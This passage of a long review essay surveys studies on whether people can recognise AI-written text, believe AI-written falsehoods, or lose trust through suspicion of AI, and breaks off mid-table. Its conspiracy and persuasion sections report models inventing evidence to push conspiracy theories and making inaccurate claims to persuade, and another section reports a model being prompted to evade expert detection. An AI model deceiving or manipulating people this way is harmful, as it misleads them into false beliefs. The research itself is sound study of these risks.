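People might do better with personal writing, where they have more experience of judging others. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2022) tested this in six experiments with 4,600 people and 7,600 self-descriptions. Airbnb hosts, users of the dating site OkCupid and freelancers on Guru.com wrote some of the descriptions, and the rest came from versions of GPT-2 and GPT-3 that the researchers had trained further on such profiles.

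In the three main experiments, people were right 50 to 52 per cent of the time. Offering some of them a $3 bonus for at least nine correct answers out of 12 made no difference, and neither did telling others after each profile whether they had been right. But people agreed with each other more often than they would have by guessing at random, which suggests they shared some wrong ideas about how machines write. The researchers therefore compared the features that made readers suspect a machine with those that were more common in machine-written profiles.

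| Feature of the profile | Effect on readers | Where it was more common |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical or repetitive content | More suspicion | Machine-written profiles |
| Grammatical errors | More suspicion | Human profiles |
| Long words or unusual word pairs | More suspicion | Human profiles |
| First-person words or family topics | Less suspicion | No clear difference |

The models had learned from thousands of real profiles, so they mentioned families about as often as people did, but readers seem to have expected a machine to be clumsy and impersonal. Unusual word pairs are also a poor sign of a machine, since language models favour likely words.

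The profiles contained some useful clues. The researchers asked another 1,300 people whether profiles were nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical, without asking who wrote them. A rule that classed a profile as machine-written if at least one in three of these raters called it nonsensical or repetitive was right 58.8 per cent of the time. People who were trying to identify machine-written profiles did worse because they also relied on misleading clues.

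A sender can exploit the features that readers wrongly associate with human writing. In the last three experiments, Jakesch and colleagues used software to select machine-written profiles with these features. Readers judged 65.7 per cent of them to be human, compared with 51.7 per cent of the profiles that people had written. The models are now very old. Participants also typically spent about 14 seconds on each profile, though people browsing a dating site may not spend much longer.

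### Thirty recent studies

Recognising machine-written text has not become easier for most people as models have improved. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies of text, images and voices from 2025 and early 2026. Only two of the 24 accuracy estimates for text were reliably above chance. One came from 576 Hungarian readers, who correctly identified who or what had written narrative texts 66 per cent of the time. The other came from 21 women who chatted with a partner that was either a person or an AI. They were right 85 per cent of the time when they knew in advance that the partner might be an AI, but only 52 per cent when they did not. The second study was very small, but its second condition is closer to ordinary life, where people are rarely told that a stranger online might be an AI.

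The figure of two out of 24 understates how well readers did. The studies were too different to pool, so Ramos calculated a margin of error for each one from the number of raters, regardless of how many texts each rater judged. Seven of the text studies had fewer than ten raters. In one of these, two people who assess applicants to a physiotherapy programme identified machine-written personal statements with 97 and 99 per cent accuracy. Their result did not count as reliably above chance, because the method gives two raters averaging 98 per cent a range of 33 to 100 per cent.

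At the low end, 20 language instructors recognised machine translations only 28 per cent of the time. For texts used to judge competence, such as application statements and academic manuscripts, the average was 58 per cent, weighted by the number of raters. The review therefore supports the claim that most groups score near chance, but not the claim that almost nobody can recognise machine-written text.

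### Three papers from one website

Some of the largest recent experiments on news come from JudgeGPT, a website where people read short news items and use separate sliders to rate whether a machine wrote them and whether they are fake. Three 2026 papers by Loth, Kappes and Pahl use its data. *Eroding the Truth-Default* uses 918 evaluations by 154 people, *Can Humans Tell?* uses 2,318 judgments by 1,054 people, and *Interrupting the Chain* uses 2,438 judgments by 504 people. All three conclude that readers have great difficulty telling machine-written news from human-written news.

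The three papers should not count as separate confirmations. The two later papers cite the same archived data set, and the counts for individual models in *Interrupting the Chain* add up to 2,355, the number of judgments implied by a statistical test in *Can Humans Tell?*. The earliest paper appears to use a smaller version of the same data, since it reports the same correlations. The totals are also hard to reconcile. *Can Humans Tell?* reports that each of the 1,054 participants rated at least five items, which would require at least 5,270 judgments, more than twice as many as it reports.

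A more serious weakness is that about 98 per cent of the items in *Can Humans Tell?* were machine-written. If the judgments followed the same proportions, only about 46 concerned human writing. The researchers found no significant difference between the average ratings of human and machine items, but with so few human items they could easily have missed a modest difference.

The imbalance can also make suspicious people appear skilled at detection. If 98 of 100 items are machine-written, someone who suspects every item gets 98 right. *Can Humans Tell?* reports that people who said they were familiar with fake news judged origin more accurately, with a correlation of 0.35. When the researchers scored individual answers as right or wrong for *Interrupting the Chain*, familiarity correlated with suspicion (0.20) but hardly at all with accuracy (below 0.12). People familiar with fake news may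 simply have been more suspicious in general.

In the later paper, a score of 0.5, the middle of the slider, meant that the reader had made no choice, but the researchers treated scores of 0.5 or more as "machine". Unless they removed the untouched sliders, they would have counted these as correct answers for machine-written items.

The separate sliders allow judgments of origin and truth to be compared. Answers that took longer than 34 seconds were right about origin 56.4 per cent of the time and about truth 74.1 per cent of the time, compared with 47.8 and 67.3 per cent for faster answers. Over a session, accuracy at recognising fake news fell from 71.2 per cent on the first ten items to 60.9 per cent on items 21 to 30, while accuracy on origin stayed at about 56 per cent. The researchers describe both patterns as exploratory. Slow readers may differ from fast ones in other ways, and people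 who rated 30 items may differ from those who left after ten.

### Readers who can tell

The strongest evidence that people can recognise machine writing comes from *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks* (Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer, 2025). Five freelancers first judged 60 English non-fiction articles, half written by people and half by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The four who did not use language models for writing recognised 56.7 per cent of the machine articles but also wrongly flagged about half of the human ones, which is close to guessing. Their average confidence was still 4 out of 5.

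The fifth freelancer edited machine-written text every day and got almost everything right. The researchers therefore recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who also did very well, and gave all five experts another 240 articles. Some came from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and some from OpenAI's o1-Pro, a model that reasons at length before answering. In two of the rounds, the researchers tried to disguise the machine-written articles, first by paraphrasing them and later by giving o1-Pro a guide to the clues the experts used and telling it to avoid them. The experts never learned which of their answers were wrong. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five experts mistook one machine-written article for a human one and was right about the rest.

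The non-users suspected any fancy word, whereas the experts knew which words the models of the time overused, such as "crucial" and "testament". The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53 per cent of their explanations and sentence structure in 36 per cent. They noticed, for instance, that models often listed exactly three things and ended on a vague, optimistic note. They also knew that human writers make more grammatical mistakes than models, while the non-users believed the opposite. Human journalists kept writing that someone "says" something, while the models more often used "notes" or "explains". One expert noticed the names of invented people, and an Emily or a Sarah appeared in 63 per cent of GPT-4o's articles and 70 per cent of Claude's.

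A panel of five is enough to show that some people have the skill, but too small to show how common it is. The panel's majority vote was also more accurate than the individual experts, who were right about 91 per cent of the time on average. The skill can be fragile, too. One expert recognised at least 87 per cent of the machine articles in each of the first three rounds, then only 17 per cent of o1-Pro's ordinary articles and none of its disguised ones. This expert had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-Pro used plenty of both. The majority vote hid the failure because the other four experts still recognised most of the articles.

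The task also encouraged closer reading than most people would give a restaurant review, because the experts received $2 per article and had to write a paragraph explaining each decision. The human articles all came from established American publications, so the results may not apply to posts or emails.

Frequent chatbot use does not seem to be enough to make people good at recognising machine-written text. In a conversation experiment described in *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), people's accuracy was not consistently related to how often they used chatbots. Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, also found no significant effect of how often people used AI. Russell's experts had spent their time editing and rewriting model output, which may teach people more about how a model writes than asking it questions does.

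Specialist knowledge seems to help in other languages too. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 native speakers who worked on or studied language technology. They averaged 87.6 per cent accuracy across nine languages, but they usually saw a human text next to a machine version, which is easier than judging one text alone. Their scores varied widely, with 100 per cent on Russian news but about 50 per cent on Arabic tweets and Vietnamese Wikipedia articles. Many of these results come from a single reader, so they may partly reflect differences between readers.

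Feedback can help ordinary readers recognise machine-written text. Milička and colleagues showed 254 Czech speakers, mostly young graduates, 17 pairs of short passages. In each pair, one passage was the human author's continuation of a text and the other was GPT-4o's. People who learned the right answer after each pair averaged 65.1 per cent correct, compared with 55.4 per cent for those who didn't. Without feedback, people tended to assume that the more readable passage was human, and they were right less than half the time when they were most confident. Feedback largely removed this overconfidence.

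It is unclear why feedback worked here but not with the online profiles. Seeing two passages side by side probably helped. The models may also matter, since the profile generators had been trained to imitate one narrow kind of writing, while GPT-4o is a general assistant with habits that readers can learn. If so, practice would help readers most when people use a popular chatbot without changing its style, and least when they disguise it.

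### Newer models and live conversation

Alan Turing proposed the Turing test in 1950 to assess whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, where people can ask questions and compare the answers. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had 284 people play a version of this game, in which a questioner chatted with a person and a program side by side for five minutes and then chose which was human. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that in their study, questioners chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in 73 per cent of games when the model was instructed to adopt a persona.

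More recent tests are small. In May 2026, 36 people completed a similar game in Finnish, which researchers in Finland ran with ChatGPT 5.2. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that the model passed. By contrast, a single knowledgeable reader in *Does AI-Generated Scientific Text Follow Human Argumentation Patterns?* (2026) correctly judged 108 of 120 introductions to research articles, some written by people and some by Claude. The reader mistook six human introductions for machine text and six machine introductions for human text.

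These results are compatible, since a model that plays a person in a short chat can fool most people while a careful reader may still recognise its ordinary prose. But one reader and 36 players are not much evidence about today's models. The clues also change, so someone who learned in 2024 to look for the names Emily and Sarah may now have to look for something else.

Readers' suspicions outside the laboratory are harder to assess, because researchers often don't know who wrote the text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) examines Amazon reviews in which customers accuse books of being machine-written. Some of these customers may be experienced users of language models who recognise the style, and others may be accusing human authors by mistake. The study does not establish which is more common. False accusations matter as much for trust as failures to spot machine-written text, and the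 non-users in Russell's study mistook human writing for machine writing about half the time.

### Authorship and truth

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text* that software can already identify almost perfectly the texts that a model wrote from start to finish. Even if readers could identify all machine writing perfectly, this would be a poor way to decide what to believe. Suppose that machines wrote 300 of the 1,000 posts in a feed, and that 20 per cent of the machine posts and 5 per cent of the human ones are false. A reader who believed only the human posts would avoid 60 false machine posts, but would also reject 240 true ones and believe 35 false human posts.

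If a reader believes every post, she is right about 905 of the 1,000. If she instead rejects every machine post, she avoids 60 false posts but also dismisses 240 true ones, and she still believes the 35 false human posts. She is then right about only 725, even though machine posts in this feed are four times as likely to be false as human ones. Because only 20 per cent of the machine posts are false, rejecting them all makes sense only if believing a false post does more than four times as much harm as believing a true one does good. She still has to check posts to find the false ones, but knowing which ones a machine wrote can help her decide which to check first.

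The clues people use to recognise machine-written text also have little to do with accuracy. Russell and colleagues did not check their articles for factual accuracy, because their experts rarely seemed to use it as a clue. Milička and colleagues told GPT-4o that its continuations did not need to be factually correct, so a participant could answer every question correctly without noticing any false statements.

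Some clues could even make a false text more convincing. Wang and colleagues found that human writing contained more exact dates, figures and names than machine writing, but the invented paragraph about bread and apples is full of such details. A reader who had learned to associate them with human authors might trust the paragraph more.

Readers may also assume that implausible text came from a machine. That would explain why people in *Interrupting the Chain* recognised machine-written items more often when the items were false than when they were true, although the false items may also have differed in style.

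Many experiments cannot show whether people are detecting machine authorship or falsehood. Schlippe, Wölfel and Mabokela (2025), in *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, asked 89 people to rate ten true articles from South African news outlets and ten false versions that GPT-4o had produced from them. Because only the false articles were machine-written, someone who recognised GPT-4o's style could have identified them all without knowing anything about South Africa. Neither style nor knowledge helped participants much, however. On a scale from 1 (definitely fake) to 5 (definitely true), the average rating was 3.38 for the false articles and 3.26 for the true ones.

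## Experiments on whether machine-written falsehoods are believed

Experiments on authorship don't show whether people believe a falsehood more readily when a machine wrote it, because a reader who cannot tell who wrote an article may still doubt its claims. Researchers have tested this with short news items and posts, and more recently with conversations in which a model tries to change a person's mind. Machine authorship makes little difference to belief in short texts, but recent models are more persuasive than human experts in conversation, apparently because they make many more claims in the time available. People seem largely unable to tell which of those claims are false.

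### News items and posts

In the earliest comparisons, people found machine-written text slightly more believable than human-written text. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* summarises two of them. In *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2022), Kreps, McCain and Brundage found that people considered machine-written news articles at least as credible as human-written ones. Spitale and colleagues (2023) showed 697 people true and false tweets written by GPT-3 or by real Twitter users. On a scale from 0 to 1, people scored 0.92 at recognising the human falsehoods and 0.89 at recognising GPT-3's, or roughly 8 mistakes in 100 compared with 11. The difference was small but statistically significant.

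With longer articles, GPT-3 was about as persuasive as human propagandists. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, 24.4 per cent of people who had read no article agreed with the propagandists' main claim, compared with 47.4 per cent of those who read the original propaganda and 43.5 per cent of those who read GPT-3's version.

In *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024) asked 988 Americans to judge ten human-written and ten GPT-4-written falsehoods about COVID-19. Participants rated the GPT-4 falsehoods as less accurate than the human-written ones, but were about equally willing to share both.

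This was a hard test for GPT-4 because the human falsehoods came from fact-checking sites and an earlier study, so most had probably already found an audience. The researchers just told GPT-4 to "write an incorrect statement about COVID-19". One human item claimed that a federal agency had proposed martial law to contain the virus. One of GPT-4's claimed that the virus spreads only in cold weather or dry places, which many people would have known was wrong by then. The result may therefore depend more on which falsehoods people saw than on who wrote them. The experiment also included no true statements, so it could not measure discernment.

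A much larger experiment avoids both problems. Stefkovics and Gere (2026), in *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, surveyed about 27,000 people in 27 European countries in May and June 2025. Each person judged eight short items about the war in Ukraine, two from each combination of true or false and human-made or AI-made. To make the AI versions, the researchers gave GPT-4o a headline and asked for a similar title, text elaborating on it and a picture. Nobody saw both versions of the same story, and nobody learned until the end which items came from AI.

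People rated 57 per cent of the true items as mostly or completely real, compared with 34 per cent of the false ones. They gave the same ratings to 47 per cent of the AI-written items and 44 per cent of the human-written ones. The table shows standardised effects, which express each difference relative to the overall spread of the ratings.

| Type of item | Belief | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
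| Human-written, true | 0 (baseline) | 0 (baseline) |
| AI-written, true | +0.08 | +0.02 |
| Human-written, false | −0.50 | −0.20 |
| AI-written, false | −0.43 | −0.18 |

The gap in belief between true and false items was 0.50 for human writing and 0.51 for AI writing. GPT-4o made true and false stories more believable by about the same small amount, so readers' discernment did not change. The extra text and new pictures might account for this small advantage. The pattern was similar in all 27 countries. People with more education, or with higher scores on a test of careful thinking, were better at telling true items from false ones, but whether AI had written an item made little difference for them too.

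These readers were also more inclined to doubt than to believe. They failed to accept 43 per cent of the true items and accepted 34 per cent of the false ones. Since most news is true, people may doubt true news more often than they believe false news in everyday reading.

The experiment covers one war and uses a pool of only 24 items. Its false stories came from existing misinformation or recurring false narratives, so it tests how well GPT-4o retells falsehoods that people invented. Background knowledge probably also helped readers tell false stories from true ones, because Europeans had followed the war for three years. Readers of the South African news that Schlippe and colleagues used, by contrast, rated false articles about as highly as true ones.

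Polish students also judged claims by their content when the style stayed the same. In *Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation*, Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write three dialogues in which a chatbot gives advice on exercise and mental health. One was accurate, one mentioned "detoxifying" the brain, and one described electromagnetic fields from muscles that realign nerve pathways. The 99 students each read one dialogue and rated its credibility out of 7. The averages were 5.30, 3.73 and 3.36, respectively. Fluent prose did not make the false dialogues as credible as the accurate one, though students rated the one about electromagnetic fields only slightly lower than the one about detoxifying. However, they were reading someone else's conversation and could not raise their own doubts with the chatbot.

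### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people could reply to a language model's arguments. The 3,996 American participants each described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75. Each person then chatted with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory. The instructions allowed the model to invent evidence in every experiment except the third. An automated fact check classed 91 per cent of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

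| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate claims only | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

Without the accuracy instruction, GPT-4o was about as good at promoting a conspiracy theory as at refuting one, and removing its safeguards made no significant difference. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after a few minutes with standard GPT-4o, which supplied fabricated evidence.

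The averages don't show that large changes in belief were more common towards the truth than away from it. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved by at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7 per cent when it argued in favour. It seems to have been easier to persuade many people that a theory might have some truth to it than to make them firm believers.

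Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments cut the share of false claims it made in favour of the theories from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent, and reduced its effect on belief by almost two-thirds. In about 15 per cent of these conversations it did not really argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it as it went through the facts. When it did promote the theory, it still had 64 per cent of the effect it had without the accuracy instruction. A model can mislead with true statements, for instance by mentioning a real government secret to make an unrelated accusation seem more likely. Checking claims one at a time would miss this.

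Without any instruction to be accurate, GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21 per cent of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince. With their default safeguards, Claude, Gemini and Grok tried to promote the theories in 88 to 97 per cent of conversations, and between 41 and 89 per cent of the claims they made for them were false. OpenAI had evidently found a way to prevent most of this behaviour by the time of the experiment.

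Corrections worked very well. After the first experiment, a fresh copy of GPT-4o read the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim, and belief ended up 5.8 points lower than before the participant had used either chatbot. The participant who had reached 99 per cent on chemical spraying dropped to 10. But someone who picks up a false belief online will seldom get a correction like this. It came within minutes, from a program that had the full transcript, after the researchers had told participants that the first chatbot had probably misled them.

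In the first experiment, people's trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a chatbot had misled them, and by 0.37 after one had argued against their theory. This suggests that a deceptive model can keep its users' trust, at least until someone exposes it. The comparison between the two groups is less dependable, because a pooled analysis of all four experiments found slightly higher trust with the model that argued against the theories.

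The models also increased belief in false theories more easily than willingness to share them. In the fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the chat and to rate how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against a theory, the proportion of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points. When they argued for it, the proportion rose by less than 9 points, even with the most effective model. People may be reluctant to publicly endorse something they only half believe. However, the posts were hypothetical, and a propagandist can generate posts with a language model instead of relying on volunteers to write them.

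### Persuasive models and inaccurate claims

Costello and colleagues mostly allowed the models to lie. Models also make false claims when the goal is only to persuade. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 models. They measured how far people's agreement with a policy moved on a 100-point scale. They also rated the accuracy of 466,769 of the models' claims, using software they had tested against professional fact-checkers.

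About 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. The most persuasive of eight strategies was to present a lot of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be persuasive. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62 per cent of claims were accurate under this strategy and 78 per cent under the others. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower.

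The researchers estimated from their data that a system combining the most persuasive settings would make 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, 29.7 per cent of them inaccurate. The average was 5.6 claims, with 16 per cent inaccurate. The combined system would therefore make between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with an average of about one.

These results do not show that falsehoods persuade better than facts. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But across all the conditions, inaccurate claims also added no persuasive power once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. A model made to produce more factual claims probably runs out of accurate ones and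 starts making others up.

Among models that the researchers had trained in the same way for conversation, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate, so a more persuasive model is not always less accurate. The trade-off seems to depend more on how developers train and instruct a model than on how capable it is.

### Machines against human persuaders

None of these conversation experiments included human persuaders, so they cannot show that a machine is better than a person at spreading a falsehood. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared models with people, with 17,422 participants in total. On average, the models were more persuasive by 0.02 standard deviations, a negligible difference, though results varied considerably between studies. The search for studies ended in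 May 2025, so the models covered range from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Newer models have far exceeded that result. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, paired people in Britain with either a model or a human persuader without telling them which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the models moved opinions by 4.6 points more. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but it still moved opinions by 4.1 points more than they did.

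The coached debaters were as persuasive as the AI only when the researchers limited it to human-length messages and human delays. Normally it answered in under a second with about 294 words, while a debater needed a minute and a half to write 54. Under the limits, the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. In these experiments, the AI's advantage came from how much it could write rather than from greater skill at arguing.

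Participants were poor at spotting errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with whether participants felt their partner had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were as closely associated with participants feeling they had learned a lot as accurate claims were. The models were supposed to provide information, so this is some evidence that people overlook errors in a fluent conversation even when nobody has told the model to lie.

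### Why conversation makes a difference

The results for short texts and for conversations are more compatible than they may seem, because the studies made different comparisons. Experiments with news items compared a machine's text with a person's, whereas Costello and colleagues compared people's beliefs before and after a chat. A short text can also change minds, as the propaganda experiment showed, but a competent person can write one just as well as a machine, so there is little room for the machine to do better.

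In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues compared reading a single message with having a conversation. A 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more than the message did. For GPT-4.5, the figures were 6.9 and 3.6. With both models, the message had about two-thirds of the effect of the conversation.

Some of the remaining third must come from volume. The newest models that Costello and colleagues tested wrote about 2,580 words per conversation, and participants wrote about 120. A conversation also lets the model answer a person's particular reasons for doubting a claim, which a news item cannot do. By contrast, giving the models personal information such as age or politics made them only 0.4 points more persuasive in the 2025 experiments, which supports the view of Simon, Altay and Mercier that fears about tailored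 messages are exaggerated.

How researchers ask their questions may also matter. In a news experiment, people read an item and immediately have to say whether it is real, which Levine would call a trigger for suspicion. Participants in the conspiracy experiments rated a theory they had chosen themselves and did not have to judge each claim as the chatbot made it.

### Lasting belief and everyday reading

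Most of the change in opinion disappears within a year. In the 2025 experiments, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 of the people who had argued with a model or a person five to ten months earlier. The models' effect had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

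A single conversation thus has a small but measurable lasting effect. Many people now talk to chatbots every day, but nobody has yet tested whether repeated conversations sustain or strengthen the effect. The follow-up also measured opinions about policy, not belief in particular claims. Someone might return to her old view on immigration but still remember a false statistic about it, or forget the statistic but keep a vague sense that there was good evidence. Costello and colleagues did not report a later follow-up, so it is unknown how long their participants would have believed in a conspiracy theory without the correction.

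Experiments with paid volunteers may overstate the effect on everyday belief, because the volunteers have agreed to give their attention. Conversations in the 2026 persuasion experiments typically lasted 14 minutes, and few people would let a stranger spend that long trying to change their mind about housing policy. The volunteers also heard only one side, while voters and patients usually hear from other people before acting on a claim.

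Other features of these experiments could make people seem more or less gullible than they are at home. Participants have little reason to check a claim when nothing depends on it. Some experiments rule out checking, as when Bashardoust and colleagues excluded people who admitted to searching the web for the items. At home, people can look things up, but they also read while tired or distracted.

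The conspiracy experiments also left out committed believers and firm sceptics. Participants had already picked a theory they found half plausible, so they represent undecided people reasonably well but others poorly.

A more important gap is whether people believe false answers to their own ordinary questions. In nearly all these experiments, someone was trying to persuade the reader, either a propagandist or a researcher who had instructed a model to do so. A person who asks a chatbot how to store bread has no opinion to overcome and probably wants to accept the answer. The Polish dialogues about exercise come closest, but the students in that experiment had not asked the question themselves. An invented figure about apples and mould might be believed without any persuasion, and it would be much less conspicuous than a claim about magnetic muscles.

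## Experiments on whether suspicion of AI lowers trust

People who don't notice that a text is false have no reason to trust the next one less. If fluent false text weakens trust, it is probably because readers who know that machines can write convincingly begin to doubt trustworthy people and reports. Researchers have tested this by telling participants that a machine may have written what they are reading, or by showing them what AI can do, and then measuring trust. Suspicion lowers trust in these experiments, but mostly in the particular people suspected, and readers of everyday messages seldom think of AI unless somebody mentions it.

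### Hosts who seemed to use AI

In the earlier of two papers titled *AI-Mediated Communication*, Jakesch, French and colleagues (2019) asked Americans to imagine booking a room and to rate Airbnb hosts from their profiles. Each rating, from 0 to 100, combined answers to three questions about whether the host would keep a clean home, care about the guest's needs and deal honestly. Real hosts had written every profile, so any difference in ratings had to come from what participants believed about AI.

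In the first experiment, some of the 389 participants learned that an AI system had written all ten profiles. Their average rating was 66.6, the same as among people who believed the hosts had written them. In the second, participants heard that AI had written some of the profiles, but not which. The more strongly they suspected that AI had written a profile, the less they trusted its host. This doesn't yet show that suspicion lowers trust, because people may suspect AI because they already dislike a profile.

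The third experiment dealt with that problem by choosing the profiles in advance. A separate group of readers identified 15 that seemed AI-like and 15 that seemed human. Each of 208 new participants then rated five profiles of each kind under one of four conditions. The table gives the average ratings, some calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| What participants heard | AI-like profiles | Human-like profiles | All profiles |
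|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts wrote all the profiles | 71.1 | 69.3 | 70.2 |
| AI wrote some, without labels | 70.3 | 71.5 | 70.9 |
| AI wrote some, with labels | 68.7 | 71.3 | 70.0 |
| AI wrote some, and participants first guessed which | 66.2 | 69.4 | 67.8 |

In all three mixed conditions, AI-like profiles were trusted less, relative to human-like ones, than when participants believed that hosts had written everything. Jakesch, French and colleagues call this the Replicant Effect, after the artificial humans in the film *Blade Runner*. But average trust across all the profiles hardly changed unless participants had to guess who had used AI. Trust shifted from some hosts to others more than it fell overall. The hosts who lost trust had all written their own profiles, so the experiment also shows that people can lose trust when they are wrongly suspected of using AI.

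Participants rarely doubted the accuracy of a supposedly AI-written profile. They complained that it lacked emotion, or thought less of a host who hadn't made the effort to write one. "Which makes me question what else they'll be lazy about," one participant commented. This is roughly what signalling theory predicts, since a profile that took no effort is weak evidence of how much effort the host will make for a guest.

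The first experiment does not establish that the penalty will disappear once everybody uses AI. Its participants had no supposedly human profiles to compare with the AI ones, so they may have judged the hosts against each other. *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms* (2024) lists later findings of the same effect in chats, online dating and email. *AI Does Not Alter Perceptions of Text Messages* (2024) points out that Airbnb is a business platform, so friends may react differently from customers.

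### Suspected and actual use in conversation

In a real conversation, people can be wrong about whether their partner is using AI, so *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023) measured suspicion and use separately. In the experiment, 219 pairs of online workers discussed by text how the platform they worked on should handle unfairly rejected work. Some participants, chosen at random, could tap on short replies suggested by Google's software. Nobody knew whether their partner had this option.

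Afterwards, people who thought their partner had often used suggested replies rated that partner as less cooperative and felt less close to them, even after the researchers accounted for actual use. Their guesses correlated only weakly with actual use (0.22).

Actual use had the opposite effect. People who used more suggested replies came across as more cooperative and likeable, possibly because the suggestions tended to be cheerful. The researchers estimated this effect from the random assignment of access to suggested replies, a method called instrumental-variable analysis, because people who used the replies might have differed in friendliness from those who didn't. Participants couldn't see who had the suggested replies, so having them could affect how a person was seen only through the messages that person sent.

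Only the benefit of actually using the suggestions is clearly causal. The researchers asked about suspicion after the conversation, so people who found a partner curt might have then suspected canned replies, in which case the bad impression caused the suspicion. The suggestions were also short phrases, so the benefit may not extend to models that write whole messages.

### Warnings about AI and belief in news

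General doubt goes further than distrust of one host or chat partner, because it would also reduce belief in true reports. *Echoes of Doubt* (Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues, 2025) tested for general doubt among 897 Canadian adults in November 2023. One group watched a two-minute video about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce a fake news story, with a picture, about Vladimir Putin's conviction for war crimes. A second group saw the same tools produce a poem and a picture of a car made of potatoes, and a third saw no video. Everyone then looked at eight headlines with pictures, of which four were genuine and four were false and AI-generated, and said whether each event had ever occurred.

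The researchers used signal detection theory to separate discernment from general doubt. They calculated two rates for each person: H, the share of false items the person called fake, and F, the share of true items the person called fake. A function z converts each rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50 per cent becomes 0 and 84 per cent becomes about 1. They used the converted rates to calculate two measures, one of discernment and one of general doubt.

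d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

The first, d′, measures how well she tells true from false, and is 0 if she can't do it at all. The second, c, measures which answer she leans towards, and is negative if she tends to say "fake".

In the earlier example, a reader believed 70 of 100 true items and 40 of 100 false ones before a warning, and 55 and 25 after it. Her H rises from 60 to 75 per cent and her F from 30 to 45 per cent. As a result, d′ barely changes, from 0.78 to 0.80, while c drops from 0.14 to −0.27.

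The Canadians were only slightly better than chance, with an average d′ of 0.15. The average was 0.12 in the group without a video and 0.14 in the group that saw the fake Putin story, so the warning did not measurably improve discernment. But people who saw that story had 16 per cent higher odds of calling an item fake, which would raise a rate of 50 per cent to about 54 per cent. The researchers found no sign that the rise was limited to false items. The potato video had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant, but the two videos' effects did not differ significantly either.

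This is fairly weak evidence of general doubt. Average c was −0.07 without a video and −0.22 after the Putin story, a change in the expected direction, but the differences between the groups were not significant. The significant result comes from an analysis that seems to treat each person's eight answers as independent, which makes it look more certain than it is. With so few items per person, the experiment could also have missed a modest improvement in discernment.

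Still, Levine's theory would predict this pattern, since the videos gave people a reason for suspicion and no means of checking. Most viewers of the Putin video said it scared them and that they no longer knew "what to believe". Yet people unfamiliar with generative AI before the experiment had 33 per cent higher odds of calling news fake than people who knew about it. That difference may have other causes, but it does not support the idea that people become more doubtful as they get to know the technology.

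### Readers who heard nothing about AI

In all these experiments, the researchers brought up AI themselves. Zhu and Molnar (2025), in *Blissful (A)Ignorance*, added a group of readers who heard nothing about it. Their 647 American participants each read one email from someone called Alex, who was thanking a friend, applying to be a nanny or a data analyst, or giving feedback on a colleague's project. ChatGPT had written all the emails. Participants then rated Alex on ten traits, such as sincerity and intelligence, which the researchers combined into a standardised score.

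| What readers learned | Average impression of Alex |
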